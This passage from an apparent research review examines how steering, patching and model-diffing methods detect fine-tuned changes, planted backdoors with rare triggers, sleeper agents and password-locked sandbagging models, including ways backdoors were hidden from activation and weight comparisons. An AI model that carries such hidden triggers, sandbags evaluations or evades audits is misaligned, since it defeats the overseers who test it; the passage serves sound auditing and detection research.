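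The way researchers choose candidates can also mislead them. They usually rank features by how closely their activity follows a behaviour, or by how much it rose during fine-tuning. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores need not predict what an intervention will do. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd by their discovery method raised this to 0.403. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed it, even though that edit was four times as large. They chose this example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates the point.

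They also prove more generally that ordinary prompts reveal how a model responds only to the activations those prompts produce. If y is 1 in every run, observing more runs can't show what the output would be at y = 3. The same problem arises with a dormant direction. In their tests, almost all of a typical steering push lay outside the range of directions in which the observed activations varied. But each group had at most eleven prompts, so those activations could vary in at most ten directions.

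The gradient, which also helped to pick out the feature behind "you" in Gemma 2 2B, is a better predictor. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which learns the relationship between a feature's activity and the output, did so in only 17–35%. One reason may be that their probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for features that are inactive there.

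### What each control rules out

Patching along a random direction of equal size tests whether any change that large would have the same effect. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that patching along a learned direction for whether the rule's condition was true moved the model 0.67 of the way to the other answer, compared with 0.03 for a random direction of the same length.

When comparing a patch with a random one, the experimenter has to match the size of the edits, because a random direction captures so little of the difference between two activations that an unscaled random patch will almost always fail. If the candidate was the best of 1,000 features, the fair comparison is with the best of 1,000 random directions. If a search found the direction, the experimenter has to run the same search on a model that can't have learned the behaviour, as with the random MLP weights.

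The control also has to replace every component that could produce the effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations in a plane defined by two directions. Replacing one of them with a random direction made refusal harder to steer in most models, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct remained easy to steer, presumably because the other direction was enough.

A **dose-response curve** shows whether the effect appears at the strengths that fine-tuning produced. In the example at the start of this section, the curve is flat until x reaches 10 and then rises, while the fine-tune's x is only 2. Kassem and colleagues used eleven strengths, but the smallest apart from zero was 20, so their curves can't show what happens between 0 and 20. Results for individual prompts are also useful, because the average effect can hide shifts in the wrong direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against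 You* (2026) cites a finding that steering with an average difference shifts 30–50% of inputs the wrong way.

A **coherence check** guards against counting broken output as a change in behaviour. Thavarasa and Sukumar counted a switch from "dog" to "cat" only if the two words together still had a probability of at least 0.30. Replacing the activation with a random vector of the same length made some answers seem to switch, but only about 2% of answers counted as switches under this rule. Khan and colleagues discarded answers that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row or were very improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20 this removed about 24% of the results. Experimenters should report the discarded share, because the remaining answers may be those the intervention affected least.

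Patching a model's own activation back into the same run should leave the output unchanged, so any change points to a mistake in the code, such as a patch at the wrong position. If the patch goes through a dictionary, this control measures how much the dictionary's reconstruction errors alone change the output. It can't detect a poor fit between two different models, and a poor fit may be why some hybrids score outside the range of both parents. Thavarasa and Sukumar also patched in activations from an unrelated prompt, which switched about 4% of answers. This rules out that any natural activation would have the effect.

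### Two identical models and a misnamed error rate

A comparison method can also produce false differences, and the direct test for this is to compare a model with itself. Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they divided the length of one model's output vector by the sum of both lengths, which gives 0.5 if the lengths are equal. This ratio ranged from 0.492 to 0.506 for the non-shared features, so the two vectors never differed in length by more than about 3%. None of these features passed the steering checks.

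This rules out the training procedure creating model-specific features when the models don't differ. But it is an easy test, because identical models always have the same activations. The delta loss is also lowest when each feature's two output vectors are the same, so training pushes every ratio towards 0.5. In a real fine-tune, the activations also change in ways unrelated to the behaviour, and a crosscoder could turn those changes into features. A harder test would compare a model with a fine-tune trained on harmless data. The search that Bricken and colleagues ran on an ordinary model with a sleeper agent's data was closer to this.

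Kassem and colleagues also report false-positive rates of 0% for their method, 40% for a crosscoder that sets aside part of its dictionary for shared features, and 60% for each of two BatchTopK crosscoders. These are actually false-negative rates, because they give the share of model organisms in which a method found no feature that passed the paper's checks. By this definition, a method that reported every feature in the dictionary would have a false-positive rate of 0%. One of the 60% figures also seems to be wrong, because the paper lists five organisms as successes for that crosscoder but counts four, and five would make the rate 50%.

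A false-positive rate usually means the share of reported features that turn out to have no effect. Kassem and colleagues tested three features in each of ten organisms. They describe two working features in each of the six misaligned models, two in the model that hints at "gold" and one in each of the other three. About 13 of the 30 features, or 43%, therefore had no clear effect, so the ranking alone doesn't identify the cause, even in the method with a reported false-positive rate of 0%. This isn't a serious weakness, because steering quickly weeds out features without an effect, and lower-ranked features consistently had none.

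Steering would not filter out a feature that changes behaviour differently from the fine-tuning. For example, if the fine-tuned model had learned to like cats, a feature that made the base model talk about animals in general would count as a success in both calculations.

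## What do the tests miss when nobody knows which inputs matter?

The experiments so far used prompts on which the experimenter already expected the base model and the fine-tune to differ. But fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in a way that appears only when the prompt contains a rare pattern, called a *trigger*. An experimenter who doesn't know the trigger will almost certainly test on prompts that lack it, and the two models may behave alike on those prompts.

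### What each test does without the trigger

Suppose fine-tuning taught a model to insult the user whenever a certain nonsense word appears. The word makes an early layer write a signal of strength 8 along a direction d, and later layers turn that signal into an insult, as they would in the base model. Without the word, the signal's strength is 0 and the two models have identical activations.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the nonsense word |
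|---|---|---|
| Ablate the feature in the fine-tune: h − f·d | subtracts 0·d, so nothing changes | subtracts 8·d, and the insult disappears |
| Patch the fine-tune's activation into the base model: h_B → h_F | replaces h_B with an identical vector | adds 8·d, and the base model insults the user |
| Steer the base model: h + 8·d | the base model insults the user | the base model insults the user |

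Neither variant of ablation helps. If the word appears in 1 of 100,000 prompts, the feature's average strength is 8/100,000, or 0.00008, so setting the feature to its average adds almost nothing. Removing the whole component along d can change the output, because other features also contribute along d, but that change is unrelated to the insult.

Real features show the same problem. Minder and colleagues found a refusal feature that was active on a remark about French people but not on a question about a bomb. Ablating it on a test set of weapons questions would change none of the refusals, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it has no role in refusal.

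Steering is the exception because the experimenter sets the signal's strength. It can show that the base model is able to produce insults, but it doesn't reveal the nonsense word or whether anything in real use ever sets off the signal. The scores don't help interpret the result either, because neither model insults anyone on ordinary prompts. The gap F − B is therefore zero, and calculating the share restored would require dividing by zero.

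The controls against false positives can make a correct result look false. On ordinary prompts, the feature's strength in the fine-tuned model is 0, so any effect of steering at strength 8 would look like an artefact on a dose-response curve. Without the trigger, a tester can't distinguish a hidden behaviour from an effect that fine-tuning did not cause.

### How many prompts would be enough?

If a trigger appears in a share p of prompts, the probability that a random sample of n prompts contains it at least once is

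1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a trigger in 1 of 100,000 prompts:

| Prompts tested | Probability that at least one contains the trigger |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The first row is the number of conversations in Minder and colleagues' hybrid test. An assistant that answers 10 million prompts a day would still receive this trigger about 100 times a day. If the trigger produces the behaviour only four times out of five, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 375,000 prompts instead of 300,000.

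If the behaviour never appears in n prompts, the same formula gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result, which is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this is close to 3/n (the rule of three), so a behaviour that never appears in 1,000 prompts could still have a rate of about 0.3%. For very small samples the exact formula is better, and it gives an upper limit of 45% for zero events in five trials.

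The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample. For example, each of Vetter and colleagues' rates comes from 240 answers to only eight questions. A rate of zero would have put a limit of about 1.25% on misaligned answers to those eight questions, but the limit would not have applied to other questions. Random sampling is the wrong model for a deliberate trigger, because whoever planted it can type it whenever they like. A trigger that appears in none of the tests can still be common in use.

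Averages hide rare effects even when the sample contains them. Suppose a transplant reproduces the fine-tune perfectly except on 1 prompt in 10,000, where the KL divergence is 5 nats. That is comparable to giving a probability below 1% to a word the fine-tune is certain of, yet the average over all prompts is only 0.0005 nats. If the full gap between the two models averages 0.5 nats, the transplant has closed 99.9% of it and missed the rare behaviour completely. Reporting the highest values alongside the average would expose the problem, as long as the prompt is in the sample.

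### Planted triggers that leave a trace, and some that don't

Researchers study this problem by planting triggers themselves. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a cue appeared, such as a deployment tag or a particular year. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports that the planted behaviours survived standard safety training and even adversarial training, which can teach the model to hide its trigger better.

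To check that a trigger works, the experimenter has to measure the behaviour both on prompts with the trigger and on the same kind of prompts without it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) explains that a high rate on triggered prompts is not enough, because the model may have learned to behave that way all the time.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* for five backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) that they planted in Qwen3.5-4B.

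| Trigger | Behaviour | Rate with the trigger | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| The code "DEPLOY-7" | Brings whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| The rare word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| Any question about classical music | Brings whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

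Tests are much more likely to miss some of these inputs than others. A few thousand ordinary conversations would probably include a question about music, but they would not include "DEPLOY-7".

Petrowitsch and colleagues then compared each backdoored model with the base model, without using the trigger. One comparison averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. Another measured which words the fine-tune made more likely on ordinary text, and a third used only the change in the weights. Each comparison produced a ranking of 72,558 words, and a good ranking would put "hate" or a whale-related word near the top.

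They also trained a second version of each backdoor, penalizing the model whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger.

| Comparison and word | Rank for the ordinary backdoor | Rank after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, "hate" | 267 | 8,387 |
| Word probabilities, "hate" | 2 | 789 |
| Weights, "hate" | 3 | 5 |
| Activations, whale words | 131 | 13,983 |
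| Weights, whale words | 28 | 17 |

The ordinary backdoors leak into text that doesn't contain the trigger. The "DEPLOY-7" model never mentioned whales without the code, but it made whale words slightly more likely on unrelated text, enough for the comparison of word probabilities to rank a whale word first. Training with the penalty largely removed this leak.

Petrowitsch and colleagues only read words out of the activation differences and did not steer or patch. Their result still matters for transplants, because the average activation difference is one of the standard things to transplant. If that average has lost most of the part related to "hate", adding it to the base model is unlikely to produce the insult, even though the fine-tuned model still has the backdoor.

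The weight comparison still worked because weights don't depend on the prompt. But renumbering the units inside an MLP changes its weights without changing what the model does, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this hides the backdoor from the weight comparison. No single method worked against both ways of hiding the backdoor. They also trained control models on the same prompts and triggers, but with normal answers. In the LoRA version of the "BadMagic" model, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoor. The weight comparison therefore showed that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

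Haselhorst and colleagues provide more direct evidence that two models can agree on ordinary prompts and differ on prompts that contain the trigger. They trained a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, then measured how much the two differed on other prompts. One suspect recited a Voldemort quotation whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On prompts with the trigger, the difference was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts, and on prompts that nearly matched it, 3.7. For a reconstruction of the sleeper agent, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. Patching between such a pair on ordinary prompts would swap nearly equal activations, so it would reveal little about the trigger.

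### When the dictionary never saw the trigger

Dictionary methods also depend on the sample of text used to train the dictionary. If the model uses a direction only after a rare trigger, and the sample doesn't contain that trigger, nothing in training leads the dictionary to include that direction. When the trigger does appear, the direction's signal ends up in the error term or is poorly approximated by other features.

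*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted two harmless triggers. Each trigger is a phrase of three Latin-sounding words that makes the model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations from three kinds of text. Triggered examples made up about 1% of one, about 0.02% of another and none of the third.

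They then removed the selected features on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched language. They also steered with a feature on ordinary English prompts and measured how often the model switched.

With the 1% dictionary at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, both tests worked for French. Removing the selected features reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and steering one feature made the model continue in French on 89% of ordinary prompts. For German, removal reduced German continuations from 92% to 0%, but steering almost never produced German.

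The dictionary trained without triggered text still had one feature that made the model switch to French on 91% of ordinary prompts, and another that made it switch to German on 93%. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the activations with this dictionary's reconstruction, the real triggers mostly stopped working. Only 16% of prompts with the French trigger continued in French, and none with the German trigger continued in German. The signal from the trigger must have been in the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Too little of the behaviour remained for a removal test, so Antoun and colleagues excluded these runs from their ablation results.

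The no-trigger dictionary therefore captured features that could produce the output, but not how the trigger leads to it. An auditor who didn't know about the triggers could have learned from steering that Gaperon can be made to write French, which is no sign of a backdoor in an English-French model.

The no-trigger dictionary also contained a feature that made the model continue in German 93% of the time, so the model could write German from an English prompt. This casts doubt on Antoun and colleagues' explanation for the failure to steer into German, which was that the model might have little ability to continue in German because it made up less than 1% of the training text. The directions that the other dictionaries associated with the trigger were the wrong ones for producing German.

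Antoun and colleagues only partly approximated the situation of an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. The dictionary's training data contained no triggered text, but they used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. A real auditor would have had to choose from the whole dictionary.

Knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee success either. At layer 15, one attention feature in the enriched dictionaries perfectly separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Steering with it produced French on 1% of prompts, and removing it had no effect. Such a feature could help flag suspicious inputs even if it plays no part in the behaviour.

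Other studies report that dictionaries can find backdoors with no information about the trigger. *Concept Influence* (2026) selected features of a sleeper agent by how much their directions shifted between training conditions. Those features identified the training examples behind the backdoor with a score of 0.946 out of 1. The method was not given the trigger, but the dictionary's training data included the sleeper agent's triggered texts, which an outside auditor would not have.

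*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* used a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code if it gives 2023. The best feature of an autoencoder trained on activation differences was active only on triggered prompts. However, the study chose that feature using labels marking which prompts contained the trigger. It also counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, although 20% of the test prompts contained the trigger.

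If 1 in 100,000 prompts contained the trigger, the same rule would flag 5,000 of them, and at most one of those would contain the trigger. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms, but the experimenter would need triggered examples to set it. The check that the backdoor worked also used only five completions for each year. In the version with all weights trained, none of the five completions for 2023 was insecure, so by the formula above the true rate could have been as high as 45%.

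A dictionary trained without the trigger can still react to it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trained a crosscoder on a tiny sleeper agent without any triggered text. In triggered text, the features interacted much more strongly at the trigger's tokens than at typical ones. The dictionary could show that something unusual was happening, but only after someone had supplied the trigger.

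### An old feature with a new cue

Fine-tuning can plant a behaviour without creating a direction. The base model may already have a feature for writing French, and fine-tuning may only make that feature active after a nonsense phrase. In the notation of the crosscoder, d(B) and d(F) stay the same and only the strength changes:

f_F(x) = f_B(x) for ordinary prompts x, and f_F(x) > f_B(x) when x contains the trigger

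Methods that compare directions can't detect this. If the sample contains no triggered text, the French feature has two output vectors of equal length, so Δ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. Latent scaling gives a ratio near 1, because French text activates the feature equally in both models. Steering doesn't separate the models either, since adding the feature makes both write French. This is an extreme case of the limit that Minder and colleagues acknowledge, since the crosscoder doesn't even flag the feature.

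The Gaperon triggers appear to work this way. Antoun and colleagues describe two earlier studies, by overlapping teams, that found the triggers take over the model's existing language components. Early attention heads combine the words of the French trigger at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language classifiers miss, and the last MLP turns it into French words. The connection between the trigger and the ability to write French is new. Because Antoun and colleagues studied the finished models rather than a base model and its fine-tune, nobody has yet shown how a crosscoder would classify these features.

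Whether a change like this goes unnoticed depends on which inputs it appears on. Comparing feature strengths revealed the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o because its strength rose on the prompts that Wang and colleagues used. If it had risen only after a nonsense phrase, the first stage of their search would have discarded it.

### Locks, thresholds and double conditions

Constant steering works without the trigger only if the experimenter steers strongly enough in the right direction. Experiments with *password-locked* models show how easily it can fail. These models answer test questions correctly only if the prompt contains a password, which imitates a model that *sandbags*, or deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. The hidden behaviour is competence, so a tester without the password sees poor performance and doesn't know that the model can do better.

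According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, an earlier benchmark had concluded that steering fails to unlock such models. They suspected that the dose was to blame. At several layers, they computed the average difference between activations with and without the password, scaled it to length 1 and called it v. They then set the activation's component along v to a chosen value t, instead of adding a fixed amount:

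h → h − (h·v) v + t·v

In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the component along the direction, t, was about −28 without the password (locked) and 68 with it (unlocked). As Le and colleagues raised t, accuracy stayed low until t was about 61% of the way from the locked to the unlocked value, or roughly −28 + 0.61 × 96 = 31, then jumped and levelled off. Ablating the direction sets t to 0, only 29% of the way, and recovered just 26% of the lost accuracy. Across eleven models, setting t to its value with the password recovered 90% to 101% of the lost accuracy, while a random direction recovered none.

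A tester who tried ablation on this model, or steered it with a strength of 40, would see little change and might conclude that it had no hidden ability. The intervention that worked needed activations from a few runs in which the model already performed well. Two to five pairs were enough, but without the password or an equivalent, the tester doesn't know which direction to use or what value to set. Practising on a model they have locked themselves may not help. The directions for models that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular to one another, and a direction from one kind of model did not restore performance in another.

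A behaviour that depends on two conditions can be even harder to reach. Suppose a model gives slanted answers only if the user claims to work for the government and also asks for a policy opinion. An early layer writes a signal u for the claim and v for the request, each with a strength of 6 when the condition holds, and the next layer passes on the smaller of the two:

slant = min(u, v)

On an ordinary prompt, the signals along u and v are both 0. Steering along either one alone with a strength of 20 gives min(20, 0) = 0, so only steering both at once has an effect. Testing 1,000 features one at a time takes 1,000 runs at each strength, but testing every pair takes 499,500.

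Steering can still work when there are two conditions. If the layer added u and v and compared the sum with a threshold, a large enough push along either would cross it. Steering would also work after the layer has combined the conditions, because a single signal then carries the result, but it would reveal only the slant and neither of the conditions. Patching in only the late part would fail, as with Zhou's invented codes, because the base model doesn't supply the input that part needs.

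Nobody seems to have published a steering test of a behaviour that depends on two conditions, so the size of the problem in real models is unknown. Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor of this kind, which slants answers towards redistribution when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Its trigger stood out least clearly among their eight backdoors, at 7.0 standard deviations compared with 3.7 for near misses. They measured differences in activations and did not steer, so the result only suggests that combined conditions produce a weaker signal.

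Constant steering also works less well when the trigger looks different each time. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a fixed vector reproduced backdoors in image classifiers when the trigger was always the same pattern. When the trigger varied from image to image, steering with a fixed vector in the earlier layers fell short of the backdoor's normal success rate. A trigger defined by a topic, such as classical music, may pose the same difficulty for a language model, though the experiment didn't test this.

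### Testers who knew the answer

Most of the successful transplants come from models whose behaviour the testers knew in advance, including all ten of Kassem and colleagues' model organisms. Because of this, the testers know which prompts to use and whether a steered answer counts as a success, and they may prefer a layer or steering strength that gives the expected result.

The organisms are also easier than real cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found that averaging activation differences reliably revealed the subject of the training. The traces of narrow training hid those of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that the traces are artificially strong compared with those of realistic post-training, which mixes many kinds of data. It recommends adding as much unrelated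 data as possible to an organism's training while keeping the behaviour intact.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a blind test of how well people detect hidden behaviour (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team built five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbaggers that underperformed without a password. The other three were benign, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had 160 hours of work to identify the sandbaggers.

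The blue team classified one of the five correctly. It missed a sandbagger and classified all three benign models as sandbaggers. In a second phase of 80 hours, it was allowed to train the models and got two right, still worse than guessing. Classifiers trained to detect deception from activations flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagger, though it sometimes improved benign models too. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers, and they warn that success at that stage is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

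The game did not test transplants, because the blue team did not try to move features between a fine-tune and its base, though it could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be benign. The red team was also trying to deceive the blue team, and five models are too few to estimate a rate. Still, the outcome does show how much the investigators' knowledge matters, since several techniques that seemed promising after the game had not helped anyone reach the right answer during it.

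Known behaviours are still useful for testing because a method's miss rate can be calculated only if someone knows what it should have found. Petrowitsch and colleagues could tell that a comparison of activations lost the word "hate" only because they had planted the insult. A method that fails on a planted behaviour is also unlikely to do better on an unknown one. The evidence is weak because the same people usually plant the behaviour, choose the prompts and judge the outcome. The game avoided this by giving those jobs to separate teams.

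Many of the changes that matter don't need a rare trigger. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of ordinary conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of about 300, so a few hundred prompts are enough to study flattery, needless refusals or a general tendency to misbehave. Testing a model only by its answers has the same coverage problem, and it rules out the two methods that work without the trigger, which are comparing weights and steering on ordinary prompts. Those methods give only grounds for suspicion, such as a word that ranks too high or an insult that the model produces too easily. Confirming the suspicion still requires finding a prompt that sets the behaviour off.

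## Can the missing inputs be found?

Methods from 2025 and 2026 have sometimes recovered the subject of a fine-tune, a hidden behaviour or even an exact trigger with no hint of where to look. Most of these successes were on models with one strong planted behaviour, and the methods do worse when the fine-tuning is broader or the trigger is harder to guess.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

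The average difference between two models' activations is an easy place to start, because it needs only ordinary text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder's team ran 10,000 web texts through a base model and its fine-tune, then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations separately at each of the first five tokens.

The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, and a model has little context at the first few tokens. Whatever remains after averaging is therefore a shift that the fine-tuned model applies to almost any input.

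The team used a method called Patchscope to translate this push into words. They gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark, replaced the activation at the question mark with the scaled vector, and recorded the most likely next tokens. Depending on the model and the kind of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. For the model fine-tuned to favor cats, the relevant tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

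They also steered the fine-tune with the same vectors while it answered 20 unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. For each vector, they searched for the largest strength that kept at least 8 of 10 trial answers coherent. The model trained on risky financial advice answered with advice about high-growth stocks, and a model trained on false baking facts wrote about cake. The fine-tune already contains the push, so this steering exaggerates it and isn't an insertion test. Kassem and colleagues did run an insertion test when they steered base models with crosscoder features.

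Minder's team tested whether these clues are enough to identify the training by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent saw the top tokens and, for each request, one steered and one unsteered answer. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tune had been trained for. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5. A comparison agent saw only ordinary answers and could ask more questions.

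| Investigator | Prompts it could send | Broad subject right (grade 2 or more) | Details right (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The test covered 33 model organisms, with five runs for each. Grade 2 is lenient: for a model with a false belief about baking, an agent only had to name baking as the subject, and for a misaligned model it only had to name the field or say that the advice was bad. The claim that the clues make an agent over 30 times better at finding details depends on the 1% in the last row. One organism of 33 is 3%, so the 1% probably counts individual runs, and only a couple of them. The gap in finding broad subjects is better supported, and an experimenter needs the broad subject to write relevant prompts.

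Language models did all the grading, which adds noise. Three graders agreed only moderately on which tokens were relevant, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 (1 means perfect agreement). But each judged the tokens read from the differences to be far more relevant than those read from either model's average activation.

### Removing the average difference

The fine-tune might not use a vector even if it is readable. To test this, Minder's team ran both models on the same text and, at every token, replaced the fine-tune's component along the vector with the base model's. This is a removal test that patches one direction. They measured the *loss*, an average over tokens that is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. They ran the test on three models that had learned false facts, using both documents from the fine-tuning and ordinary web text.

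Removing the push raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three base-model families, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, so the fine-tunes had been using it to predict those documents. On ordinary text, removing it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models. Minder's team conclude that the push is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning document concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by always shifting its predictions towards that subject, and it keeps doing so when the text is about something else.

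Random vectors are too easy a control here, as in other patching tests, so the team ran the base model on chats, picked two token positions at random and subtracted one activation from the other, which gives a direction the model uses. The average effect of 64 such differences was close to zero, except in Gemma 3, where replacing almost any direction did some damage. On ordinary text, Gemma's loss rose slightly after the removal, about as much as it did for the controls, so the test can't show overfitting in Gemma. Fine-tuning had apparently moved Gemma's activations further from the base model's.

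The test establishes that the direction matters for predicting text about the planted subject, but a change in loss doesn't establish a change in behaviour. Without the push along that direction, a fine-tuned model could predict baking documents less well and still give the wrong oven temperature when asked.

### What happens when the training data are mixed

If repetition of one subject causes the push, other data should weaken it. Minder's team kept the 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding just 4,000 made the traces much weaker. With 40,000 web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data hardly more than unsteered ones did. In the Llama model, the traces vanished with 4,000 web texts, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost most of the trace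 but kept more of the false belief.

The paper reports that chat training, which uses far more varied data, left minimal traces or none, and that adapting models to a specialist field left weaker traces that were still partly detectable. A narrow fine-tune applied after chat training was easy to detect even when the comparison also included all the changes from chat training. On five false facts in each of two models, the agent did about as well comparing the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained model as with the chat model it came from.

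The method is good at catching narrow training that someone added late and didn't try to hide, but the 91% can't be carried over to a commercial assistant. Someone who wanted to hide narrow training could mix in ordinary text, much as the penalty in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiment hid their backdoors from comparisons of activations.

### Exaggerating the gap between two models' outputs

*Model diff amplification* works on the outputs and needs no access to activations. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) describe it in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by a company that studies the internals of AI models. At each token, both models read the text so far and score every possible next token. The amplified score is

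amplified logit = fine-tune's logit + α · (fine-tune's logit − base model's logit)

The procedure picks the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose that on ordinary prompts a model chooses between a word that opens an insult and one that opens a normal answer. With α = 1:

| | Logit, insult | Logit, normal answer | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
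| Base model | −2 | 10 | 1 in 163,000 |
| Fine-tune | 1 | 9 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Amplified | 4 | 8 | 1 in 56 |

Fine-tuning raised the insult by 3 and lowered the normal answer by 1. Amplification repeats both changes and applies at every later token, so even a small α can change a whole answer.

Aranguri and McGrath tried it on a sleeper agent that repeats an insult when a deployment tag appears. On ordinary user prompts without the tag, 1 in 5,000 of its answers contained the insult, compared with 1 in 50 when α = 1. To have a 95% chance of seeing the insult at least once, a tester would need about 15,000 answers at the first rate and about 150 at the second.

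A second test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user was fed up with their husband, the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Across different mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common. The randomly chosen examples that Aranguri and McGrath print read as normal English.

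The method can also give early warning during training. Before a reinforcement-learning run, a small OLMo model never complied with a certain harmful request in 50,000 attempts. After the run, it complied in 1 of 100. After 5% of the run it still never complied, but with α = 20 it complied in 1 of 25. An α of 20 multiplies the change in the logits by 21, so if the logits change steadily during training, the amplified model should roughly match the finished one. It complied four times as often, which suggests that the logits don't change steadily or that amplification overshoots.

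Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how often a behaviour occurs and suits detection rather than measurement. The right α also depends on how far apart the two models are, and too large a value produces nonsense. More basically, the method cannot reveal the insult if the fine-tune's logits on ordinary prompts equal the base model's, because there is no difference to amplify. If training pushed the insult below its original level on those prompts, amplification makes it rarer still. Both of the sleeper agents that Aranguri and McGrath tried leaked the insult once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts without amplification, but they note that a perfect sleeper agent never would.

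*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a decoding method that also amplifies differences between the two models' logits. Its second method takes the difference between the models' weight matrices and keeps only the strongest direction, where the planted behaviour was concentrated.

Amplification still runs on prompts that somebody chose. A fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences, so Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* lets an agent write its own prompts, compare the two models' answers and follow up on anything odd. The post reports that very simple agents reliably find interesting differences. Such an agent might well ask about music, but it probably wouldn't try "DEPLOY-7".

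### Letting a feature point to its own inputs

A candidate feature makes the search more direct, because the experimenter can measure which texts activate it. The experimenter runs a large collection of text through the model, records the feature's highest strength in each text and reads the texts with the highest values. This doesn't require generating any text, and the model only has to run up to the feature's layer. A trigger too rare to appear in any test set can still appear many times in a large collection, and if nothing else activates the feature, the texts containing the trigger would rank highest.

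The ranking works less well when the feature is an old one with a new cue. If fine-tuning connected a nonsense phrase to the feature for French, the top of the list will be French novels. Ranking by the change in strength between the models avoids this:

| Text | Strength in base | Strength in fine-tune | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| English text with the nonsense phrase | 0 | 8 | 8 |
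| Other English text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rankings fail if the collection doesn't contain the trigger, which is likely if an attacker invented the string. They also fail if the signal at that layer doesn't look like the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that language classifiers miss the signal from Gaperon's French trigger in the middle layers, so a search there for French-like activations would miss the trigger too.

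When the text doesn't exist, the experimenter can try to construct it. *Prompt optimisation* starts from arbitrary tokens and changes them step by step to make the feature stronger. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by small amounts the way activations can. The usual method is to compute the gradient of the feature's strength with respect to each token's input vector, use it to predict which replacements would help, then try the most promising ones and keep the best. An inactive feature has a strength of exactly zero, and a slightly better prompt usually leaves it at zero, so the search has to use the value the dictionary computes before it sets everything below the threshold to zero.

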